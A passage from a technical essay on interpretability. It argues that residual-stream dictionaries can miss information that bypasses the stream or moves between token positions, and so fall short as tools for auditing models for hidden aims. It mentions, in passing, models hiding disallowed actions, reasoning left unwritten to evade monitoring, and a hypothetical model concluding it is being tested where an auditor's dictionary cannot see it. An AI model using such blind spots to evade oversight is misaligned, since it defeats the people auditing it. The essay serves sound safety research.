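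Several interpretability researchers were less impressed. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions on his blog, thezvi, and concluded that the essay was good work that some people had oversold. He said the share of interpretable neurons had not jumped from 1.7% to 90% on a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% comes from a 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and the 90% is for neuron poles in a much newer one. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is a smaller source of uncertainty than deciding what counts as one meaning.

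Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines this too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, an objection that bears more directly on coverage. In the example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons. SAE latents have the same problem, so it is no reason to go back to dictionaries.

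### How much coverage a purpose requires

The goal of a complete account has lost priority at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team historically aimed to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey says that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work now or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic science.

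Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress empirically. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the new approach as work on proxy tasks, testable stand-ins for the problems that matter.

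The case for judging coverage by purpose is that the percentage of variance explained means little without knowing what the unexplained part contains. Suppose a developer wants to catch a model covering up a disallowed action. If a monitor catches 99% of cover-ups in realistic tests, it does not matter for this purpose that it leaves 35% of the variance in the residual vectors unexplained. A dictionary that explains 99% of the variance would not help if the evidence of a cover-up were in the remaining 1%. Someone who judges by purpose can therefore accept a one-layer reading for some jobs without believing that it covers the model.

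Some purposes do require a nearly complete reading of the model. A partial reading may be enough to investigate a known incident, because investigators can start from what the model did and look for what it represented just before. But a developer who wants to show that a model has no hidden aims has to rule out anything relevant in the part that nobody has read. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional, has said that a large fraction of a network may be unobservable. If he is right, interpretability alone may never provide this assurance.

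The reasons Lindsey gives at the start of the post for the Anthropic team's shift are about urgency. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to hide disallowed actions, so developers need to find out why. These are good reasons to do other work first, but they don't settle whether a complete decomposition is possible or whether safety work needs one. If anything, the growth of unwritten reasoning makes gaps in a reading of the model's internals more serious, because developers have less text to check that reading against.

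### The premises in dispute

People who want an explanation of the model's mechanisms can accept that the residual stream holds everything later layers use. They dispute the fourth premise, that knowing the stream's contents is enough, at least when the goal is to understand how the model reached an answer.

Cammarata and the other defenders of neurons challenge the third premise, about what a dictionary keeps, with an objection more basic than reconstruction error. Even a dictionary that rebuilt every vector perfectly could divide the vectors along directions that don't match the model's own parts. Their position also counts against the fourth premise, because the stream receives only the neurons' combined output.

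Judging coverage by purpose makes the third and fourth premises true for some readers and false for others, because both refer to what the reader needs. None of these views gives a reason to doubt the first two premises, that nothing bypasses the stream and that the reading covers every token position. Those premises depend on the model's architecture and on which vectors the researcher reads.

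## Model designs in which information bypasses the residual stream

The bottleneck argument's first premise, that nothing bypasses the residual stream, depends on the standard transformer equations, which several recent open models don't follow. Information bypasses the stream at layer $\ell$ if a layer above $\ell$ uses it and it can't be computed from the layer cut $X^{(\ell)}$ and the model's weights. A complete reading at layer $\ell$ has to include both the cut and any information that bypasses the stream there.

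### Stored state that is not a bypass

Models store a lot of information outside the residual stream without bypassing it in this sense. For example, an ordinary KV cache is not a bypass, because a program can rebuild it from the residual vectors.

The state of a recurrent layer is another. In linear attention, a layer replaces its growing list of keys and values with a state of fixed size, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. The layer updates this state $S$ at each token:

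$$S_i^{(\ell)} = R_\ell\big(S_{i-1}^{(\ell)},\, x_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

If the recurrence is traced back to the first token, the state depends only on $x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_i^{(\ell-1)}$, which are all in the cut below. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses recurrent layers of this kind for 69 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Reading only the newest token position would miss what the state holds, but reading every position would not.

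### Sliding-window attention

The only mismatches in the KV-Direct rebuild were the keys in Gemma 3 4B's sliding-window layers. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced KV-Direct, attributes them to how Gemma encodes position. The model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position $j$, and the matrix $R_j$ represents that rotation. According to the paper, a sliding-window layer counts positions from the start of the window, $w$, so the cache holds $R_{j-w}k_j$, while the rebuild gives $R_j k_j$.

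This would not be a bypass even if it were right. The key would still come from a residual vector at the same layer and a position that the software knows. Counting from a different starting point doesn't change the attention scores either, as long as the query uses the same starting point, because the dot product depends only on the distance between the two positions:

$$(R_{i-w}\,q_i)\cdot(R_{j-w}\,k_j) = (R_i\,q_i)\cdot(R_j\,k_j)$$

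The evidence in the paper doesn't fit the explanation well. The formula predicts an error only when $w$ is not zero, but the test prompt had 24 tokens, too few for Gemma's window to have moved. Elsewhere the paper reports errors in the keys indistinguishable from zero on the same model at lengths of 16 to 256 tokens. Gemma's output was also the same with and without the cache.

Gemma's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance, when a separate program recomputed keys and values layer by layer. Qasim and colleagues say that this simple recomputation skipped the position handling and the mask that hides tokens outside the window, so the fault is in the recomputation, not the architecture.

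### Keys and values from an earlier layer

Sharing keys and values across layers is a true bypass. Brandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention*, let some layers reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer, which saves memory because the cache has to store them only once. If layer $\ell$ reuses those of layer $s$, its attention update becomes

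$$y_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + W_O^{(\ell)}\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j^{(s)}, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(q_i^{(\ell)}\cdot k_j^{(s)}\big)$$

Layer $\ell$ still computes its own queries from the current stream, but it uses keys and values computed from the stream that entered layer $s$. At any layer $m$ from $s$ to $\ell-1$, a complete reading must therefore include both the cut $X^{(m)}$ and the keys and values of layer $s$ at every position.

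Brandon and colleagues trained models of one and three billion parameters from scratch. Sharing keys and values between pairs of adjacent layers halved the cache with little loss of accuracy. In one of the smaller models, nine consecutive layers used the keys and values of layer 9. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.75, compared with 13.60 for a similar model that shared in pairs. A long bypass may therefore increase prediction error only slightly.

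Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* lists cache sharing among the features of Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops. Its successors, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, also share caches. According to Raschka's *kv sharing*, the last 20 of E2B's 35 layers and the last 18 of E4B's 42 compute no keys or values. Each of these layers reuses the keys and values from the most recent layer that computes them and has the same attention type, sliding-window or full. To capture all the information that later layers use, a reading of E2B at layer 25 therefore needs two sets of keys and values in addition to the residual stream.

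Above layer 15 of E2B, no layer computes new keys or values, so the residual vector at one position can no longer affect any later position. When the model predicts the next word after a prompt, its last 20 layers can copy information from earlier positions only through the shared keys and values. A dictionary at layer 25 would show active latents throughout the prompt, but only those at the last position could affect that prediction.

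*A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) describes ResFormer, which passes the first layer's values to all later layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some sparse-attention models whose layers share only the choice of which positions to attend to, while each layer keeps its own keys and values. That choice also bypasses the residual stream, but it carries much less information.

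### A dictionary at layer 15

Suppose layer 20 reuses the keys and values of layer 10, and a researcher has a perfect dictionary for the stream after layer 15. The model reads either "Mary said that" or "Tom said that" and predicts the next word.

Suppose for simplicity that the residual vector at the name has two entries. The first is 2 for a woman's name and −2 for a man's, and the second is 1 for any name. Layer 10 uses the second entry as its key and the first as its value. The MLP in layer 12 then sets the first entry to zero by adding its negative. No attention head has yet copied that entry to another position. Layer 20 gives the name an attention weight of 0.9.

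| | "Mary said that" | "Tom said that" |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the name entering layer 10 | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Value computed by layer 10 | 2 | −2 |
| Vector at the name after layer 15 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Amount copied to "that" by an ordinary layer 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount copied to "that" with sharing | 1.8 | −1.8 |

The cuts after layer 15 are identical for the two texts, so an ordinary transformer would have to make the same prediction for both. A model with sharing can still predict "she" for one and "he" for the other. The same dictionary latents are active for both texts, and none of them represents gender.

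A real model would probably not erase the information so completely, and a dictionary at layer 15 might well have an active latent for a woman's name. But layer 20 would still copy the older version from layer 10, so switching that latent off at layer 15 might not change the prediction. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use gender here.

Splicing at layer 15 has a similar problem. It leaves the shared keys and values untouched, so layer 20 can recover information that the dictionary lost, which makes the dictionary look better than it is. To fix both problems, the researcher would have to read or replace the shared keys and values as well, perhaps with a second dictionary on the stream that enters layer 10.

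### Token embeddings at every layer

Besides the usual embedding before the first layer, Gemma 3n and the two small Gemma 4 models have per-layer embeddings, which give every layer its own vector for each token. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $p^{(\ell)}(t_i)$ is its vector for layer $\ell$, the update has the form

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_i^{(\ell-1)},\; p^{(\ell)}(t_i)\big)$$

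These embeddings are a large part of the model. Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion parameters without its embeddings and 5.1 billion with them, according to Raschka's *per layer embeddings*.

The cut at layer 15 no longer determines the output, because the layers above it receive new information about each token, so a complete reading has to include the text. This is a much smaller problem than shared keys and values, since anyone auditing the model has the text anyway. The vector for "bank" at a given layer is also the same in a text about rivers as in one about money, so this route can't carry anything the model has worked out from context.

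DeepSeek-V4, an open model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a similar bypass in its first few layers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), these mixture-of-experts layers choose the experts for each token based on the token's identity, not the residual stream. This bypass doesn't affect a reading taken in the middle of the model.

Gemma 3n uses per-layer embeddings and cache sharing. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation also lists a method called AltUp, which keeps several parallel versions of the residual vector.

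### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections also keep several streams, typically four, at each position. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, give the update rule. Let $Z$ be a matrix whose $n$ rows are the streams at one position. For a sublayer $F$,

$$Z_{\text{new}} = B Z + C\, F(A Z)$$

The weights in $A$ mix the streams into a single input vector for the sublayer, the weights in $C$ distribute the sublayer's output among the streams, and the weights in $B$ mix the streams with each other. These weights depend partly on the streams' current contents. If $F$ is an attention sublayer, it also uses the inputs at earlier positions.

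The original design doesn't limit $B$, so multiplying by it at every layer can make signals explode. Xie and colleagues found that signals were amplified by up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. Their manifold-constrained version, from DeepSeek, requires the entries of $B$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones before the sublayer adds its output. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash both use this version, and DeepSeek has released their weights.

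Together, all the streams at all positions still determine the rest of the computation, so nothing bypasses them. However, no single vector plays the role of the ordinary residual vector. The sublayer's input $AZ$ is the right size for a dictionary, but it is only one mixture of the streams.

Suppose there are two streams, and a feature has strength 3 in the first and 1 in the second. If layer 15 weights the streams equally, the feature has strength 2 in its input, just as it would if the strengths were 1 and 3. But a later layer with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would receive the feature at strength 2.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, assuming the streams have not changed. To cover all the information, a dictionary therefore needs every stream as input, so with four streams its input is four times as wide as a single stream.

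*Ablate and Rescue* (2026), which studies how these streams affect a model's behaviour, notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. Some evidence suggests that it matters which stream one reads. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a related design with four branches that never mix. In a comparison with an otherwise identical model without the extra branches, one branch preserved the outputs of early attention layers across many layers, while the other three carried information only locally. Someone who read only one of those three would miss most of the information carried across many layers.

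### Attention over earlier layers' outputs

*Depth Memory* (2026) interprets hyper-connections as a memory that layers write to and later layers read from. Attention residuals, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Attention Residuals*, use a more explicit memory. The model keeps the outputs of earlier sublayers separate, and each new sublayer chooses how much of each to use. Let $v_0$ be the token embedding at some position and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the outputs of successive sublayers there. The input to sublayer $m$ is

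$$h_m = \sum_{r=0}^{m-1} \alpha_{r\to m}\, v_r, \qquad \alpha_{r\to m} = \text{softmax}_r\big(w_m \cdot \text{norm}(v_r)\big)$$

where $w_m$ is a learned vector. In an ordinary transformer, every $\alpha$ would be 1. Chen and colleagues wanted to change this because the ordinary sum grows with depth, which makes each layer's contribution a smaller and smaller part of it.

*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that attention residuals let layer 30 retrieve layer 3's original output, which it could not separate from an ordinary sum. The vector $h_m$ is a mixture computed for one sublayer only, and the next sublayer computes its own. An output with a weight of 0.01 in the mixture a dictionary is applied to could have a weight of 0.6 in the next.

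In the full version, a complete reading after layer 15 needs 31 vectors per position: the embedding and the outputs of 30 sublayers. Developers usually use a block version, which needs fewer vectors because it adds up the outputs within each group of layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how each sublayer then attends to the embedding, the sums for all finished blocks and the partial sum for the current block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model with blocks of four layers. By this rule, a complete reading after its layer 15 needs five vectors per position: the embedding, three finished sums and one partial sum.

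The largest known example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026. It is built on attention residuals, according to the Kimi announcement. Models in the same family can still differ in design. Chen and colleagues tested attention residuals on the Kimi Linear architecture, but the released Kimi Linear model uses ordinary addition, according to Raschka's *attention residuals*.

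### Models with unpublished architectures

Researchers can identify these bypasses because the developers published the designs. If a developer keeps the architecture secret, outsiders can't check the first premise. They can't test it from the model's answers either, because a model with shared keys and values can perform almost as well as one without. Anthropic has not published the architecture of Claude 3 Sonnet, so readers of Templeton and colleagues' results have to trust that all information crossing the middle of the model passed through the vectors given to the dictionaries. There is no particular reason to doubt this.

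Even with published weights, researchers may not know whether a model has a bypass if someone else runs it. *BellowsKV* (2026) surveys methods that make later layers of a trained model reuse earlier layers' caches without retraining. A company could use one of these methods to save memory, which would add a bypass after researchers had trained and tested their dictionary.

Someone with access to the running model can check whether information bypasses the residual stream by repeating the KV-Direct patching test. An ordinary transformer has to pass this test because, as Qasim and colleagues explained, "there is nowhere else for information to reside". They left models that share keys and values across layers to future work. Those models could fail the test, because the layers above the patch would still receive keys and values from the other run.

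## Information that moves between token positions

The bottleneck argument also assumes that the reading covers every token position. The vector at the last position of a prompt is enough to determine the prediction only after the last attention sublayer, but people often look only at that position.

### A fact at position 3

Take a model with 60 layers and a dictionary on the residual stream after layer 40. A text begins "Password is heron", with one token per word, so "heron" is at position 3. After some small talk, the text ends "so the password is", with the last "is" at position 50. Suppose the query of an attention head in layer 45 at position 50 matches the key at position 3. The head copies the value from position 3 to position 50, and the model predicts "heron".

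After layer 40, the model has not yet copied "heron" from position 3 to position 50. The latent for "heron" is active at position 3. The active latents at position 50 might represent a request for a password, and they could be the same if the text had begun "Password is otter". Someone who reads only position 50 can't tell which word the model will write, even if the dictionary reconstructs the vector there perfectly, because that vector is only part of the layer cut.

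Models depend heavily on this copying. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained a small GPT-2 model in which no position could use the keys and values of earlier ones. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 5.33, compared with 3.28 for an ordinary GPT-2, so it typically gave the correct token about an eighth of the probability that the ordinary model did. They cut off attention to earlier positions in every layer, so the result doesn't show how much of the copying happens in layers above the middle.

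Ma and Rui (2026) traced one such move by layer in *Where's the Plan?*. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. They patched one position at one layer, replacing its vector with the corresponding vector from a run on a line ending in "fear", and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word worked in early layers and largely stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the line break after it began to work, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. A dictionary halfway through this model would therefore be at about the depth where the rhyme information moves from one position to the other.

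In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme word kept its influence across the layers, and patching the line break did almost nothing. The line break, which is the last token of the prompt, was therefore the right position to read in Gemma's later layers but not in the other two models. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and the confidence interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%, but the models differ by much more than this uncertainty.

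### Results that never reach the dictionary's layer

Reading all 50 positions solves the password problem, because the layer cut includes "heron" at position 3. It doesn't reveal what the model computes above layer 40.

Suppose positions 101 to 104 contain the numbers 7, 5, 9 and 4, and the model adds them up, one number per layer.

| Position | Number in the vector after layer 40 | Layer that does the addition | Total copied from the previous position | New total |
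|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 7 | none | none | 7 |
| 102 | 5 | 41 | 7 | 12 |
| 103 | 9 | 42 | 12 | 21 |
| 104 | 4 | 43 | 21 | 25 |

Layer 42 can copy the 12 because layer 41 has already added it to the stream at position 102. A dictionary after layer 40 could have active latents for 7, 5, 9 and 4, but the totals 12, 21 and 25 are not in the layer-40 stream at any of these positions.

Results computed above layer 40 cannot later reach the dictionary there by any internal route. The vector $x_j^{(40)}$ depends only on the tokens up to position $j$ and on layers 1 to 40. Layers 42 and above can use what layer 41 computes, at the same position or a later one, but lower layers cannot. A chain of such computations can have up to 20 steps, one in each layer from 41 to 60. After that, the result can only influence which token the model writes. That token then enters the model at the bottom and passes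 through layer 40 as part of the text. In Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, so the answer may return as text, but the intermediate computation never does.

In general, the limit is $L - \ell$ consecutive steps for a dictionary after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers. The steps can be far apart in the text, because the KV cache keeps the keys and values of layer 42 for the rest of a conversation, and a head in that layer can copy a result from thousands of tokens earlier. Many chains of steps can also run in parallel. Moving the dictionary up to layer 55 would reduce the limit to five steps, but a dictionary that high is close to the final-layer case, where it shows little more than the next word.

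Twenty steps is what the architecture allows, not something anyone has observed in this example. Wu and colleagues did train small models that learned a chain of two. Their two-layer transformers received a sequence of random numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and had to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

where $z_n$ is 1 at randomly chosen positions and 0 elsewhere. The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ is no use for the answer at position $n$, but it may be needed at the next ten positions. Linear probes on the trained model found only $x_n$ in the input, $\sin(10\,x_n)$ after the first layer, and the sines from the previous ten positions after the second. The model had apparently computed each sine where the number was and collected the results one layer higher. Anyone reading the stream below the first layer would have found the raw numbers and no sines.

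Defenders of the bottleneck argument can reply that the cut at layer 40 still determines every total in the table, and the layer-cut proof shows that this is correct. But the dictionary shows only the inputs to each total, and a reader would have to run layers 41 and 42 to get the 21. The prompt also determines every total, so the same defence would work for someone who read only the prompt.

The difference matters if the total is a conclusion an auditor cares about. Suppose a model detects artificial-looking file names at one position and inconsistent dates at another, and layer 43 combines them to conclude that the model is being tested. The dictionary at layer 40 may show both observations, each harmless on its own, but no latent for being tested. A defender of the argument could add that training should favour computing a conclusion in lower layers if it is useful throughout a long answer.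 That is plausible, but someone would have to check it for each kind of conclusion.

### How a head selects what to copy

Even when the cut contains everything a head will copy, the active latents don't show which part the head will select. Suppose the text contains two passwords, "heron" from the user and "otter" from a configuration file, and the dictionary has an active latent for each. In layer 45, the key at "heron" is $(1, 0)$ and the key at "otter" is $(0, 1)$. If we ignore all other positions, a query of $(3, 0)$ at position 50 gives "heron" a weight of 0.95 and "otter" 0.05, and a query of $(0, 3)$ reverses those weights.

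Two models could have identical vectors and active latents after layer 40 but output different passwords because the head's query matrix $W_Q$ differs.

Qasim and colleagues write the score between two positions directly in terms of their residual vectors. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out scaling, normalisation and the encoding of position,

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} M x_j, \qquad M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

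If a dictionary represents the two vectors as sums of latents, with activations $f_n^{(i)}$ and $f_m^{(j)}$, the score becomes approximately

$$\sum_n \sum_m f_n^{(i)}\, f_m^{(j)}\; d_n^{\top} M d_m$$

Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. The activations come from the dictionary, but the factor $d_n^{\top} M d_m$ depends on the head. With 300 active latents at each position, there are 90,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. A dictionary can therefore help explain why a head attends where it does, but only together with that head's weights, and a model has many heads above layer 40.

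An informal study of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, tabulated the strongest pairs of latents for heads in layer 13, using the weights and the dictionaries of neighbouring layers without running the model. Many of the top query–key pairs matched a latent with itself. In one head, for example, legal terms at one position matched legal terms at another. The tables of what heads copy were often easier to understand. One head turned a latent for scientific research into one for completed actions, which fits how scientists write up their work. But the same head's strongest connection ran from the word "little" to mathematical equations, and the study had no explanation for it. Many of the latents' automatic labels were poor, and the calculation ignored the MLP and positional encoding. Tables like these list what a head would do if both latents were active, so they don't show what it does on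 a particular text.

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method can follow the influence of one latent on another in a particular text, including between positions. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use it in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and explain that its values are exact only when the attention patterns are taken as given. The method can show that a latent at "heron" influenced a latent at position 50 through attention, but not why an attention head attended to "heron" rather than "otter".

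Attention patterns alone don't show how information moves either. To find out how Gemma-3-27B moves a rhyme to the line break, Ma and Rui had to intervene on several heads at once. They ranked the heads by their attention from the line break to the rhyme word. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 had attention weights of 0.95 to 0.99, but replacing their outputs with those from a run on the other rhyme changed almost nothing. When Ma and Rui also replaced the outputs of the next two heads on the list, the rhyme changed in 46% of completions. In a stricter test that isolated the path from the rhyme word through the five heads to the line break, it changed in 57%, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector at the line break. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect.

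### Preparing for later tokens

A latent at one position may carry information that the model uses at a later one. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something at a position because it will be useful at later positions, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

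An auditor can treat the latents at each position as mainly about the next token if breadcrumbs fully explain how the model prepares for later tokens, but not if the model pre-caches. Switching off a pre-cached latent may leave the next token unchanged and alter a sentence much later, so a test that checks only the next token would wrongly classify the latent as irrelevant.

To tell the hypotheses apart, Wu and colleagues used myopic training. Normally, training on an error at position 50 also adjusts how the model computes the vector at position 3, which teaches it to prepare. Myopic training blocks that adjustment but still lets position 50 copy whatever is at position 3. The myopic models did badly on the task with the sines, which requires preparation. When 30% of the positions needed the sum, their error was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for ordinary training and 1.26 for always answering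 zero.

On natural language, myopic training raised GPT-2's cross-entropy by only 0.12, from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a cross-entropy 2.05 higher than ordinary GPT-2. So GPT-2 benefits greatly from information at earlier positions, and most of that information would be there even if training didn't reward the model for preparing it. In the Pythia family of models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important with size. The myopic Pythia models were trained from ordinary pre-trained versions, so part of their gap may come from having to unlearn earlier behavior.

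*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap, 3.29 against 2.53, in tiny models trained on children's stories. Stricter myopic training may explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues let an error at position 50 adjust the matrices that compute the keys and values of earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues blocked that too, which makes it harder for a model to learn what to copy.

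Rofin and colleagues also tested individual latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They set a latent to zero at one position and compared the change in the model's predictions for later tokens with the change for the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in predictions for later tokens}}{\text{change in prediction for the next token}}$$

The latents with the highest and lowest $Q$ were more likely than others to be about code or other formal text. This makes sense for the high values, since a program's opening bracket matters until something closes it. Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear predictor to predict tokens further ahead from a single residual vector. The latents it relied on tended to have low $Q$, so the latents that best reveal later text were not the ones that influence it most. They take this as strong evidence that the ability to predict later tokens from one vector comes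 from breadcrumbs.

Larger models do prepare for some words before writing them. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Of the five model sizes whose latents they examined, only the largest (14 billion parameters) reliably chose "an". Its latents for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such latents to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. With rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

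How far ahead text can be predicted from the activations at one position depends on the task. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar decline in models' written reasoning, with longer foresight only in tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found short planning horizons in text generated from a grammar and longer ones in path-finding problems. The latents at the end of a prompt therefore reveal little about most of a long answer in ordinary prose.

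### Present information and used information

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, Ma and Rui's probes could read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, but the Llama model used the copy at the rhyme word. When the researchers replaced the line-break vectors in every layer of that model at once, only 2% of completions switched to the other rhyme, compared with 75% when they did the same at the rhyme word. Someone who found a latent for the rhyme at the line break could therefore easily mistake it for a plan.

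Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model has nothing to plan. They count a representation as planning only if it causes the model to write both a later word and earlier words that lead up to it.

A theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) makes the distinction between present and used information more important. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that in standard transformers, different prompts almost always produce different vectors at the last position. Here "almost always" means that if the weights start at random values and ordinary training adjusts them, the probability that any two prompts share a last vector is zero. The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no two vectors equal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the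 closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last layer.

Reading a single position can still miss the password, even if the vector there identifies the whole prompt and so determines everything the model will do next. The vector can identify the prompt without representing its contents in a form that later layers can use. Suppose a head in layer 10 gives "heron" a weight of 0.0001. The vectors at position 50 for "heron" and "otter" then differ very slightly, which is enough for the theorem but far too little to make a latent active. A checksum similarly distinguishes a file from practically any other, but nobody can read the file from it. In the example, the model gets the password from position 3.

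Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering a prompt also needs more than one position. It takes the vectors of all positions at one layer and works from left to right. At position 1 it tries tokens from the vocabulary until the model produces the observed vector. It keeps that token, moves to position 2 and does the same. Using gradients to choose promising tokens, the method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without a mistake, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. The guarantee of correct recovery allows errors in the vectors of up to half the smallest distance between the vectors that different next tokens would produce, so it would cover a dictionary's reconstruction only if the reconstruction error were that small.

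The researchers leave recovering the input efficiently from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on GPT-2, also starts from the vectors at every position. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) considers a model invertible only if someone can find a practical way to invert it. The theorem about the last position doesn't meet that standard by itself.

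Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the information is still present, and that this gives probing a sound foundation. The first conclusion is right, but if the last vector contains every fact in the prompt, a sufficiently flexible probe could in principle find any of them, so finding one is no evidence that the model uses it. To learn what the model uses, an auditor has to change the information and see what happens, as Ma and Rui did. Recovering the prompt also does little to help an auditor who already has it, though it matters for privacy if a company stores the vectors.

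### Too many activations to read

Covering every position in a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces up to 300,000 activations if up to 300 latents are active per token, as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of these activations concern grammar or exact wording.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this, the turn-averaged SAE. For each turn in a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the model, the researchers average the residual vectors of all its $T$ tokens at one layer:

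$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} x_i$$

They train an SAE to reconstruct these averages. If both kinds of dictionary have 300 active latents per input, a 1,000-token turn gives 300 activations to read instead of 300,000.

They tried this on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An auditor would want to know about the wrong answer.

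Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of latent on a set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description 77% of the time. Using only the latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged ones and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. The judge was a language model, and its preference doesn't show that the turn-averaged latents capture everything important.

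Averaging activations over a turn can hide brief features. A feature with strength 8 at a single token in a 1,000-token turn adds only 0.008 to the average, while a feature with strength 0.5 at every token adds 0.5. An ordinary SAE could show the first feature clearly at its one token, but a turn-averaged SAE would probably miss it. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, so it can't show which token the model copied from or whether a feature became active before or after the model acted. Since no layer takes the average as input, researchers can't test the dictionary by splicing its reconstructions into the model.

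An auditor could use turn-averaged latents to choose which turns to examine and then read those turns token by token. This would work well for a model that is evasive throughout an answer, but badly if the only sign of trouble were a latent active at one token, because the auditor would have no reason to choose that turn.

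## What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

The bottleneck argument's third premise is that a dictionary keeps what the residual vectors hold. A dictionary splits each vector into two parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

Researchers can label the directions that make up the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, but the reconstruction error $e$ has no labels. If $E^{(\ell)}$ is the set of errors at all positions, the result of the layer-cut proof becomes

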